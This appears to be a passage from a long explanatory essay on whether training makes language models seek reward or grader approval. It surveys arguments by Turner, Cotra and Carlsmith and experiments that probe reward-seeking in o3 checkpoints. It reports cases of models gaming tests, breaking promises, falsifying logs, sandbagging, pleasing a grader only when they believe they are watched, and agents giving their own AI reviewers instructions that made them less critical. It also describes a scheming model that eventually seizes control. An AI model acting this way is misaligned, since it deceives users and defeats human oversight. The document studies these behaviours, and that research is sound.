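Here $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make that response more likely. The reward $R$ determines only how far the parameters move along that direction and whether they move forwards or backwards, and the network never receives $R$ as an input.

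A toy model with only two internal computations shows what this strengthens. Suppose the model either praises or criticises a poem, and the log-odds of praise are

$$z = w_h h + w_k k$$

One computation sets $h$ to 1 when the user sounds hopeful, and another sets $k$ to 1 when it predicts that the grader would reward praise. Otherwise they are 0. The weights $w_h$ and $w_k$ determine how much each contributes. If the model praises 60% of the time, and praise earns 1 while criticism earns 0, the average reward is 0.6. After one response that praises the poem, the weights change by

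$$\Delta w_h = 0.16\,\eta\,h, \qquad \Delta w_k = 0.16\,\eta\,k$$

If both computations were active, the update strengthens them equally. If the model never predicted the grader's reaction, $k$ is 0 and the update strengthens only the response to hopeful users.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the target

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued from this mechanism that trained models do not generally optimise for reward. He defined a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A tidying robot would qualify if it preferred pressing its own reward button to putting rubbish in the bin.

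This definition is only about what an agent chooses, so a model could meet it without representing reward internally. That makes it different from the represented-judge reading of approval-seeking.

While the robot was learning to tidy, its network was presumably processing rubbish and bins, so the updates strengthened computations about them. Suppose it later learns that someone presses a button to trigger these updates. If the robot pressed the button, it would become more likely to press it again, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. If it cares about tidy rooms, it even has a reason not to press the button, much as people avoid a drug because they foresee that it would change what they care about.

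Turner argued that selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that want high reward, just as evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who want food, company and status. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If the only red object in a maze is the one that earns reward, training favours going to red things as strongly as it favours pursuing reward.

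The argument refutes the idea that reinforcement learning produces reward optimisers by definition, but it doesn't establish how often training produces them. Even in the toy model, training can produce one, because whenever the model makes and uses predictions about the grader, an update strengthens them.

### Where the argument may not apply

Turner restricted his claim to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with an explicit model of the world. Other systems do search for reward. Best-of-N selection picks the highest-scoring answer, and game-playing programs can look ahead for the moves with the highest predicted value. The restriction matters less for chatbots, since developers mostly train them with the methods his claim covers.

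A more serious objection is that a policy-gradient method can produce a network that itself pursues reward. Suppose a network is trained to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. If the network has no information about past rewards, it learns to pull left, and it keeps doing so out of habit if the levers are swapped after training. A network that sees a record of its recent rewards, trained with the same algorithm on levers that occasionally swap, learns to switch after a few failures. It still switches when its parameters no longer change, so it is adjusting its behaviour to keep getting reward.

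A coding agent that runs tests, reads the results and tries again resembles the second network. It can use the results to judge how it is doing, and training favours doing so. An ordinary chatbot gets less feedback within one conversation, although a user's thanks or complaints can serve a similar purpose.

Language models also begin reinforcement learning with a concept of reward. Turner's robot had to learn to tidy before it could learn about buttons and updates. A language model has already been trained on text about exams, bosses, performance targets and AI training, so from the start it can produce thoughts about the grader, which reinforcement learning can strengthen.

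A model that lacks a concept might still acquire it, because training can build computations that were absent at first. Networks that start with random parameters learn to recognise faces, for example. If predicting the grader gets more reward than doing the task, gradient descent has some tendency to find that strategy. Turner replied that a higher reward explains why an outcome would be favoured but doesn't describe the steps that lead to it. An agent that never tries an action gets no reward for it, so it may never learn to take it.

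### Turner's revision

In a later essay, Turner accepted the point about language models. He withdrew his argument that reward can't become a main goal because agents learn about it too late, and wrote that he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. One reason is that models are trained on many stories in which clever AI systems chase reward, and may imitate those systems. Another is that language models have proved easy to steer towards almost any priority, including reward if someone asked for it.

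But he denied that recent reward hacking shows models optimising for reward. "Reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well, for example by writing the tests' expected outputs into a program. In reward optimisation, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the code that calculates it. Turner regards nearly everything observed so far as specification gaming. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually led a model towards altering its own reward function. The model did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

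It isn't always clear whether a model is pursuing reward. In one case, a model asked to speed up a program overwrote the timer so that it reported zero. This changed part of what the grader measured without making the program any faster. A model that does this may be pursuing something like "pass this task by any means", which is closer to reward than to what the user wanted, even if the model would never alter the reward function.

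A model's written reasoning doesn't show whether it pursues reward, either. A model that mentions getting a higher reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a way of talking about AI that it learned from text, pursuing reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake. Turner has said he would change his mind if ordinary reinforcement learning produced a system that chooses reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and that tries to influence the reward signal itself.

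The same distinction applies to flattery. A chatbot that praises a weak poem because praise scored well in training is exploiting a flaw in the grading, whether or not it wants approval. Showing that it wants approval would require cases in which it gives up helping the user to get a good rating.

### Why understanding the training might pay

The opposing case assumes a model that understands how people train it. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, imagines a company that uses human feedback to train a powerful model called Alex on many kinds of tasks. One task is giving business advice, where the reward depends partly on how promising the ideas sound to evaluators and partly on how well they work when people act on them.

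Alex would learn that it is a machine-learning model and learn a good deal about the people who evaluate it. Cotra compares it to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking. When Alex knows the evaluators are wrong, it gets more reward for telling them what they already believe than for telling the truth. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, for example, Alex would have got more reward by not saying that the Earth goes round the Sun.

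Cotra calls the resulting strategy "playing the training game". It means making behaviour look as good as possible to the people in charge, and knowingly disregarding what they want when that gets a higher score. More careful evaluators would change which answers score highest, but Alex would adapt to them. Being honest could at best get Alex the same score, and only if training contained no situation in which it could see that a dishonest answer would score higher.

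Suppose a pleasing but dishonest answer scores higher in a share $q$ of training situations, by an average of $g$. A model that gives such answers only when they score higher earns an average of $qg$ more per answer than an honest one. If $q$ is 2% and $g$ is 0.5, the advantage is 0.01. But predicting evaluators takes effort and sometimes goes wrong. If the effort and errors together reduce the average reward by more than 0.01 per answer, the honest model scores higher. Cotra's conclusion therefore depends on the model being able to predict evaluators easily, and on training being thorough enough for small differences in reward to affect the model.

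Cotra doesn't assume that Alex will want reward. Training might instead give Alex many different motives, as evolution did for people, and Alex might try to earn high reward because doing so protects those motives. In the scenario, Alex eventually tries to take control from people in either case, but the argument about evaluators doesn't depend on that ending.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) separates these possibilities more sharply by defining a training-gamer as a model that understands its training process and deliberately aims at some part of the reward process. Carlsmith compares a training-gamer to an engineer who works to get good performance reviews, unlike one who just tries to make good widgets. The first engineer may value good reviews for their own sake, or may want them because they lead to a raise that would help buy a nicer house.

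Carlsmith agrees with Turner that the structure of training doesn't settle whether a model will aim at reward, but he still thinks the hypothesis that it will deserves special attention. If a model had some other goal, such as satisfying its curiosity, developers could create situations in which pursuing that goal lowers the score, and training would then weaken the goal. The goal of getting a high score would survive all such corrections.

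Even if a model does pursue reward, "reward" could mean several things. The model might aim to make the evidence look good, to get a high rating from a person or a reward model, or to have a large number stored in a database. These outcomes occur together during training, so training can't easily favour one over another, but aiming for different ones could lead to very different behaviour outside training.

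The same difficulty arises for approval. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, the researcher Evan Hubinger says human approval is the training target he cares about most, and that the most likely sycophant is a model whose goal points to its concept of human approval. Carlsmith is wary of treating approval as the target, and suggests that the natural target is whatever people approve of, such as helpfulness and honesty. In an ideal training process, a model aiming at either target would give the same answers, but the approval argument concerns cases where the two targets lead to different answers.

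### Several motives can fit the same training

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, put these arguments into one framework. A cognitive pattern is any computation inside a model that influences what the model does. Reinforcement learning gives more influence to patterns that lead to well-rewarded behaviour. To predict which patterns will gain influence, one can draw a causal diagram from the model's actions, through reward, to its later behaviour when people use it. One can then look for patterns that would cause their own selection.

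In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. An agent motivated to pass only correct tests would earn less than one that also passed mistaken tests and pleased the reward model. An agent motivated to see high numbers in the log files would earn high reward if it pursued them by passing tests. If it learned to edit the logs without changing the reward used in training, the edits would earn it no reward.

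Three groups of motives could fit this training equally well:

- **Fitness-seeking:** the model aims at reward, or at something else closely tied to whether training preserves its influence. Reward-seeking is the best-known form.
- **Scheming:** the model aims at a later result, such as long-term power, and scores well because this helps it keep its influence until then.
- **A patchwork:** the model has many narrower motives and habits that together score well, such as passing tests in code and sounding warm in conversation.

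The motives that developers intend may not be among those that training favors most. If the grader sometimes rewards flattery, a model that gives honest advice earns slightly less in those cases than one that flatters. Developers can reduce this disadvantage by correcting the grader or by using inoculation prompting.

Approval-seeking can fall into more than one group. A habit of agreeing with users is part of a patchwork, while a drive to satisfy an internally represented grader is fitness-seeking. A drive to please the user falls somewhere in between, depending on who supplies the reward. If paid raters supply it, the user's approval is one of many things that tend to go with a high score. If the reward is the user's thumbs-up, as it partly was for the GPT-4o update, pleasing the user is almost the same as seeking reward.

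Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds a form of approval-seeking aimed at developers. Such a model's main goal would be for things to look good to its developers, so that they never notice anything they would want to fix. It could be stern with users and still seek approval in the strict sense.

The framework describes behaviour but doesn't establish which mechanisms produce it. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that one could describe any behaviour as a large enough collection of narrow motives. The groups are useful only where they lead to different predictions.

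### One flawed business plan

Suppose a hopeful user shows a chatbot a plan to sell snack boxes for £20 each. Ingredients and postage cost £23 a box, so each sale would lose £3, and the model can see this. In training, its grader rewarded encouragement and rarely checked the sums. In one version of the conversation, the model believes that the same grader will score its answer, and in the other, it believes that nobody will.

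| What drives the model | With the grader | Without a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the user, as the developers intended | Points out the loss | Points out the loss |
| A habit of encouraging hopeful users | Praises the plan | Praises the plan |
| Pleasing the user | Praises the plan, if the user seems to want praise | The same |
| Getting reward | Praises the plan | Depends on whether it still acts as if someone were grading |
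| Staying in use | Praises the plan, unless this might lead developers to withdraw it | Gives whatever answer developers would like if they found out |
| Scheming for a later end | Praises the plan, if this helps it keep its influence | Probably gives ordinary advice, since the plan offers it little |

With the grader present, most of the candidate motives lead to the same answer, so a flattering reply is weak evidence for any one of them. To distinguish the habit from the wish to please the user, the test needs a user who wants criticism, because both can produce flattery even without the grader. If the same hopeful user says that investors will see the plan tomorrow and asks for every weakness, a model that wants to please them should mention the £3 loss, while a model with a fixed habit may go on praising.

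Behavior in the reward row is the hardest to predict, because it depends on how the model treats the possibility that it is in training. Redwood Research distinguishes models that always act on that possibility from models that give their other motives more weight when training seems unlikely. Suppose a reward-seeker can get a good score by flattering the user. It values the score at 1 and honesty at 0.3, and believes there is a 10% chance that someone is grading the conversation. If it weighs the score by that chance, the score is worth 0.1, less than honesty, so it tells the truth. If it always acts as though it were in training, the score is worth 1, and it flatters the user even when it thinks it is almost certainly unobserved.

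Training may favour a model that behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being graded, because a model that relaxes when it thinks nobody is grading will sometimes be wrong. Redwood Research points out that this pressure could be weak if the model is never as sure during training as it is later that nobody is observing it. Either way, a model that behaves the same with and without a grader could still be seeking reward.

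Another candidate shows how hard it is to separate motives from beliefs. If an honest adviser loses reward for criticising plans, training might leave its wish to help intact but change its idea of what helps. It would then praise the snack boxes in both versions because it believes people need encouragement. If someone convinces it that the user would rather avoid losing money, it should change its answer, even if the grader still rewards praise. A model with only a habit would not respond to the new information about the user, and a reward-seeker would keep praising as long as the grader rewarded it.

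### What could break the tie

If several motives earn the same reward, something else must determine which one a model learns, possibly simplicity. A single aim such as "get a high score" covers every task, whereas a patchwork of habits needs a separate part for each, so the single aim may take fewer parameters to represent. Scheming, in which a model scores well in training to serve a long-term aim, has a similar advantage. A great many long-term aims would also lead a model to score well, so training has many ways to arrive at one.

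Speed, however, favors habits. A schemer has to work out that scoring well serves its distant aim, and a reward-seeker has to work out what the grader wants, but a model acting on habit can respond at once. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning hurts a schemer more than its simpler aim helps. Overall, he estimated a chance of about 25% that training with standard methods on long real-world tasks would produce a schemer, assuming the model is goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat more capable than people.

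Parts of a motive that never affect behaviour in training might also fade. A schemer, for example, needs something like a rule to stop seeking reward when a better route to its aim appears. If no such route appears during training, the rule may disappear and leave a reward-seeker. Habits and reward-seeking can coexist too. A model could rely on quick habits in familiar cases and think about the grader only when no habit fits.

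Pretraining matters because reinforcement learning rarely reaches the highest possible score. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without discovering some of the reward hacks that would have raised their scores, and so stay closer to the behaviour they learned from text. Like Korbak and colleagues, they compare the result to Bayesian updating. Pretraining therefore makes helpful characters more likely than their scores alone would suggest, as the persona selection model would predict, but it also teaches models the concept of reward and exposes them to stories about machines that crave it.

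The variety of training tasks may matter most for reward-seeking, because asking what the grader wants could help on every task, while a habit learned in poetry reviews doesn't help with code. In a simplified case, a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 of reasoning about the grader. On each kind of task, this reasoning at first scores somewhat better than habits specific to that task, so training doubles the odds before those habits catch up. If the gain carries over fully between tasks, training on $N$ kinds of task multiplies the odds by $2^N$. The chance that the model reasons about the grader is then about 3% after 5 kinds of task, 51% after 10 and 97% after 15.

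The result depends entirely on the assumption that reasoning about the grader scores better than habits do. Under that assumption, if the odds of such reasoning start at one to a million, about 20 kinds of task would bring them to even. If habits score equally well from the start, the odds never change, and if habits score better, more kinds of task make the reasoning rarer.

What counts as a different kind of task is also uncertain. Developers may use thousands of prompts but only a few kinds of grader, and Mallen and Shlegeris note that a model might need only one motive for each kind of grader to score well. Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3's reasoning model, for example, used only four kinds of grader, so a model could score well with four separate motives and no general interest in reward.

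The order of training could also matter. If a grader catches a crude trick early on and penalises it, the model may stop trying anything similar and never find a subtler version that would have earned a high reward. Two models trained with the same graders could therefore end up with different motives, a difference the selection model can't predict from the rewards alone.

Developers then select again when they test the trained model and decide whether to release it. As a test, they could honestly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A pure reward-seeker that believed the offer would accept, even if it knew the developers would probably retrain it afterwards, whereas a model that wanted to stay in use would refuse. Redwood Research warns that if developers keep training against what such tests reveal, they may remove the easily noticed reward-seekers and keep models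 that care about what developers can see.

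## How can we test whether a model acts to please its grader?

We can't tell from ordinary behaviour whether a model wants a high score. A model could have several motives for praising a loss-making plan to sell snack boxes, and its honest reports are just as ambiguous when the grader rewards honesty.

The model's written reasoning offers some clues, but a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down, and the reasoning it does write may have little to do with its answer. A better test is to keep the task the same and change what the model believes about its grader. If its answers change to fit the new belief, they probably depend on some representation of the grader rather than on a fixed habit.

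### A model built to exploit its judge

Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues changed a language model's beliefs in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by teaching it about errors in reward models. They also trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others, although training had never rewarded it for doing so.

Separate habits can't easily explain the extra cases, because no reward had strengthened them. They were connected to the rewarded cases by the information that reward models favoured such answers. This fits the represented-judge reading, with the reward model as the judge.

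However, the researchers set out to build such a model by giving it facts about reward models and then rewarding it for acting on them. Ordinary training doesn't teach models this way, so the experiment shows that a language model can have this drive, but not that the drive arises on its own.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for the same drive in models not designed to have it (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They fine-tuned each model on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. Half described an automatic grader that gives higher scores to one style of code, and the other half described another party that prefers the opposite style. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model on documents with the two preferences swapped.

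None of the style choices had a right answer. One was between building a Python list in a single expression, called a list comprehension, and building it step by step in a loop. The other two were between single and double quotation marks, and between code that handles errors gracefully and code that stops at the first error. The grader's preference conflicted with that of either coding assistant users or OpenAI's leadership, or, as a control, with an invented European law.

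None of the documents described AI systems acting on these preferences. If they had, the model could have copied the behaviour without aiming to satisfy anyone's preferences.

In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team gives the measure as

$$\text{grader gap} = R_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is one style, such as list comprehensions, and $\neg f$ is the alternative. $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the opposing party, and the subscripts show which style each prefers. $R_f$ is the share of a copy's answers that use style $f$. If the first copy wrote comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 30% of the time, the gap would be 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero, and one that sided with the opposing party would have a negative gap.

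The test needs an opposing party, as the researchers learned when they first tried changing beliefs about one party at a time. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law required list comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions to please the leadership. Similarly, a model that only wants to help its user might adopt the grader's style because it assumes the user likes it too. The documents rule out this assumption by stating that the user prefers the opposite.

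To compare checkpoints, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate $R$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, before subtracting. A rise from 50% to 60% then counts as 0.41 and a rise from 98% to 99% as 0.70. Without this step, a model that already used one style almost all the time could show little change.

### Does the method find the right judge?

To check that the test didn't always point to the grader, the researchers tried it on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right party every time. The version trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 points in favor of the grader over users.

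The test worked less well on the version trained to please users. On the three other sets of coding tasks, that version slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the test, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and, of the three trained preferences, the one for users was the least firmly learned.

The evidence for the second point is mixed. When asked directly whom it served, the user-pleasing version named users on 82% of questions, while the grader-pleasing version named the grader on 99%. But in 54 held-out trials where the parties wanted different things, the user-pleasing version sided with users 72% of the time, and the grader-pleasing version sided with the grader 67% of the time. The two versions were therefore about equally loyal in their actions. The test may be worse at detecting a wish to please users, the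 wish that matters most for chatbots.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. For list comprehensions, the average gap between the grader and the other parties was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that had learned to cheat. The same kind of training raised the gap from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently got the impression that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more deeply.

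The documents never mentioned cheating, so the larger gaps suggest that these models had become more sensitive to graders in general. The two models are a particularly useful check because Højmark and colleagues didn't train them. The team had revised its documents and settings many times before getting reliable results, and a method developed that way could produce the results its designers expect.

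### Sensitivity to the grader grew during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run in the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities, and the checkpoints had no safety training. The team fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three styles, six pairs of parties and two directions per pair, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

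On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whether the opposing party was users, the leadership or the law. For all three, the researchers put the probability that this preference for the grader had grown between the first and last checkpoints at essentially 100%. The model's preferences between parties other than the grader changed much less, so it hadn't just become more obedient to anyone the documents described.

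The increase was clear on the short Python tasks, but the gap between the grader and users probably shrank when the coding task came with an ethical dilemma.

Later checkpoints also recalled the documents more often in their reasoning, so the gap might have grown because they recalled the beliefs more easily. The gap still grew when the team counted only answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, but this left very few answers from the earliest checkpoint, at most 1.1% on any of the ten sets of tasks added for this experiment.

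Another possible explanation is that a model thinks of graders more readily as it becomes a better programmer, because graders have more to do with programming than company leaders or European law do. The checkpoints' reasoning often mentioned the grader's preferences but hardly ever those of the other parties. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing the grader against something even closer to programming, such as Python's official style guide, but they haven't yet done so.

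### A promise kept only when honesty pays

Quotation marks matter little, so the researchers repeated the test on honesty. In one coding task, the model needs access that it can get only by promising a supervisor never to use a certain tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finished tasks no matter how the model finishes them, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

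| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded completion didn't make it dishonest. The other copy changed much more. It usually kept its word once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents said the leadership wanted the task finished.

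A fixed habit of finishing tasks would not have changed so easily. The documents may have made promises more prominent in general, which the researchers suspect is why both copies of the early checkpoint broke fewer promises than before. But both copies of the late checkpoint learned from documents about honesty, so this effect can't explain the difference between them.

In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report for regulators. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

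In one transcript, a copy of the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run tests, which would fail if it kept its promise, so it should complete the task. Højmark and colleagues selected this transcript as a striking example, so it doesn't show how often the model reasons this way. The rates in the table don't depend on such selection.

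### Why not just put the grader's wishes in the prompt?

One test that takes little effort is to tell the model in its prompt what the grader wants. In one such test, the prompt asked for a random odd number but also contained a stray block of data indicating that a grader would reward even ones. Højmark and colleagues report that a late o3 checkpoint answered 4 to satisfy the grader.

This example is easy to understand, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments with documents because the researchers chose it for illustration and a model might reasonably treat unexplained data in its prompt as an instruction.

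Prompt-based tests also didn't rank the checkpoints consistently. Both the early and the late o3 checkpoint leaned towards a grader described in the prompt, but the early one leaned further in two of the three places where the description could appear. On five other tests of this kind, each checkpoint scored higher on two, and they tied on the fifth.

Højmark and colleagues think more capable models are more likely to recognise an open conflict between a grader and a user as a test. If so, even a thorough reward-seeker might side with the user, because it expects the real evaluator to reward loyalty. It would then pass the test despite having the drive the test was meant to detect.

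Fine-tuning a model on documents about graders means the prompt can contain only an ordinary task, with no obvious clue that the model is being tested. Future models might still notice that some of their beliefs are implanted. The team scanned roughly 80,000 answers for such suspicion and found one in which a model wondered whether the information about graders was a red herring. The scan would miss any doubts that a model didn't write down.

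### Counting how often models reason about grading

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya took the more direct approach of counting how often models wrote about being graded or watched. In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the story. Here it means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model is in, such as possible hidden tests. This reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the feedback or oversight, or doesn't know whether it is in training.

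Over the same o3 run, the share of answers in which the model recognised that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as lying or sabotage. The share stayed at zero on tests of engineering ability. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test, including in one scenario where the reasoning hardly got longer.

They also compared the end of this run with the o3 that OpenAI released, which had since gone through safety training.

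| Test | Metagaming, end of run → released o3 | Misaligned actions, end of run → released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |
| Underperforming on purpose when high scores have a cost | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

Safety training didn't remove metagaming in general. The apparent success on the log test may mean that the model learned to be honest for good reasons, or just that it stopped writing down its thoughts about grading. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which.

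We also can't tell from the counts what the model does with such thoughts. In another scenario, a model could lie to a safety review board. It wrote more and more about oversight and rewards during training, but by the end it misbehaved about as often as at the start. A model can think about its grader and then ignore it, so metagaming isn't the same as reward-seeking.

In real use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of sampled conversations inside OpenAI with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures don't show that ChatGPT metagames more often, because they come from different models and one counts conversations while the other counts replies. Both include only written reasoning that the initial screening flagged.

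Some reasoning about graders appears only in a network's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads this activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of the sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

During training, Claude Fable 5 increasingly reasoned about graders without writing that reasoning down. When Anthropic suppressed its internal representation of a grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is stronger evidence than a count of how often such reasoning occurs, because it shows that the representation affects what the model does. But the changes were mostly in style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour.

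### A high score as a means to something else

A model might also want a high score to protect something else. If it thinks one answer is right but expects its grader to reward another, it could give the other answer because it wants the score for its own sake, or because it hopes to avoid training that would weaken its honesty.

Either motive would make the model's answers follow the grader's preferences, so we could not use the grader gap to tell them apart. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking.

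Changing what the model believes about training might separate a wish for a high score from a wish to protect its honesty. If the model learned that its answers in some episodes would be scored but would not affect its parameters, it would have no need to protect its honesty in those episodes, but it could still want a high score.

### Do graded tasks predict everyday behaviour?

Almost all of this evidence comes from coding exercises and staged dilemmas, which resemble the tasks models are trained on, so models may behave differently in everyday use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Yet some people who program with that model every day report hardly ever seeing it cheat. If it were always trying to find and satisfy a grader, it would spend much of its time searching for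 answer keys that don't exist.

On this view, reinforcement learning teaches a model to pursue a score only when a task looks graded. In ordinary use, the model keeps fixed habits from that training, such as stock phrases and overstated claims of success. These habits can persist even after a user says they are annoying, whereas a model trying to please that user would drop them.

Other users disagree about how often agents cheat and exaggerate. Those who leave agents to work alone for hours on very hard tasks report more of both than those who check the work often. So the length and difficulty of a task, or the lack of supervision, may matter more than whether the task looks like a test.

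Good everyday behaviour is also compatible with reward-seeking. When a model can't guess how a grader would score a realistic request, doing what the user wants may be its best way to earn a high score. A reward-seeking model might also keep stubborn habits because it expects a grader to like them, though the simpler explanation is that they are only habits.

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They suggest that a model might rely on habits in ordinary chat but think about graders when working as a coding agent. If so, we can learn little from the o3 results about why a chatbot flatters someone who shows it a poem.

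### The missing test of human approval

The documents in the o3 experiments also described the grader as a program that scores code, not a person, and the run was capabilities training. The results are good evidence that a model can become more sensitive to what it believes an automatic grader rewards, but they don't show that the model wanted human approval or that RLHF would have had the same effect.

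The comparisons involving users also give no evidence that the model increasingly sought human approval. During the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, while the balance between users and OpenAI's leadership hardly changed. A model that has learned to anticipate automatic graders might also learn to anticipate human raters, but that is a guess.

Højmark and colleagues have not applied their method to users' approval after RLHF, and apparently no other published study has either. Such a test would need checkpoints from before and after training on human ratings. It would also need different documents, in which what users rate highly differs from what is good for them. Otherwise the motive is unclear, since a model that uses double quotation marks for a user who prefers them may want to help rather than to be liked.

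For instance, one copy could learn that people rate heavily hedged medical answers highly but make better decisions after reading plain ones. The other copy would learn the reverse. The gap is the first copy's rate of heavily hedged answers minus the second's.

| What drives the model | First copy | Second copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' approval | Hedges | Answers plainly | Positive |
| Users' benefit | Answers plainly | Hedges | Negative |
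| A habit of hedging | Hedges | Hedges | About zero |
| A grader that the documents don't mention | Same as the second copy | Same as the first copy | About zero |

If RLHF makes models seek users' approval, the gap should grow from the first checkpoint to the second. The raters in RLHF are often not the users, so a full test would also need documents about what those raters reward.

A gap of zero would be hard to interpret, because the model could be acting from a fixed habit, be trying to please a different judge or not have absorbed the documents. Researchers would first have to show that the test can reliably identify a model trained to please users, the task on which the existing version did worst.

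## What do other training signals teach models to pursue?

If training on approval makes models seek approval, training on a different signal should produce a different drive. Developers use several other signals, and each can reward answers that lack the quality the developers wanted.

| Signal | Intended quality | What else can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Working code and correct answers | Code written only to fit the tests |
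| An AI judge with written principles | Answers that follow the principles | Answers that sound principled or suit the judge's tastes |
| Human ratings minus a penalty for agreement | Answers people like for good reasons | Agreement that the detector misses |
| Human ratings given after the consequences | Advice that turned out well | Advice whose costs nobody sees |
| Sample answers that ignore the user's opinion | Judging the claim itself | Contradicting users, if the users in the samples are always wrong |

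### Tests that a model can cheat

A unit test leaves no room for flattery, but a program can pass simply by containing the expected outputs.

Developers can measure this kind of reward hacking with impossible tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes three sets of these tasks. One has time limits that no program could meet, another demands impossibly short solutions, and the third asks for a classifier with an unreachable accuracy score, which may lead the model to train on the test data.

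If such a task ends up in training, reinforcement learning strengthens the cheating. Suppose the algorithm samples 16 attempts, where 15 are honest and score 0 and one cheats and scores 1. The group's average is about 0.06. The algorithm subtracts this average from each score, which gives the cheating attempt 0.94 and each honest attempt −0.06, so training makes cheating more likely and honest failure less likely.

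In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved more widely. In one test, they asked the model about its goals and preferences. One explanation, from the persona selection model, is that a character who cheats on tests is more likely than average to be dishonest elsewhere. This theory also predicts less harm if the training prompts permit the cheating, a technique called inoculation prompting that MacDiarmid and colleagues also studied.

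Automatic scoring doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI trained a model about the size of o4-mini on maths, code and reasoning questions, without any safety training. During reinforcement learning, its alignment scores improved on every chat test except one about blackmail. How often the training rewarded cheating may explain the difference.

Automatic tests also don't remove sycophancy that a model already has. Olmo 3 agreed with users' opinions more often after reinforcement learning than before it, and during a training run meant to improve its capabilities, o3 became more sensitive to what its grader rewards. Replacing the human rater with a program removes one reason to flatter, but a model can keep the habit if no test penalises it, and can also learn to tailor its answers to what the program rewards.

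### Judges that apply written principles

Constitutional training replaces human ratings with a model's judgements, which are based on written principles. Anthropic's original method, Constitutional AI, also uses the principles in an earlier stage. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and revises it. SFT then teaches the model to give the revised answer directly.

A principle can state that the model shouldn't endorse a false claim, whereas an ordinary reward model has to learn this from ratings. The judge still has to detect that the claim is false, and it may choose an answer for sounding careful.

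AI judges can also be too easy to convince. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents whose write-ups convinced reviewers that the agents had accomplished something when they hadn't. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that kind of cheating. Agents that launched their own AI reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that made the reviews less critical.

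These are one researcher's impressions, not measured rates. But if reviews like these determined the reward, training would favour persuasive reports over finished work. Wen and colleagues found a similar effect with RLHF, which made wrong answers more convincing to their human evaluators.

### Teaching reasons as well as answers

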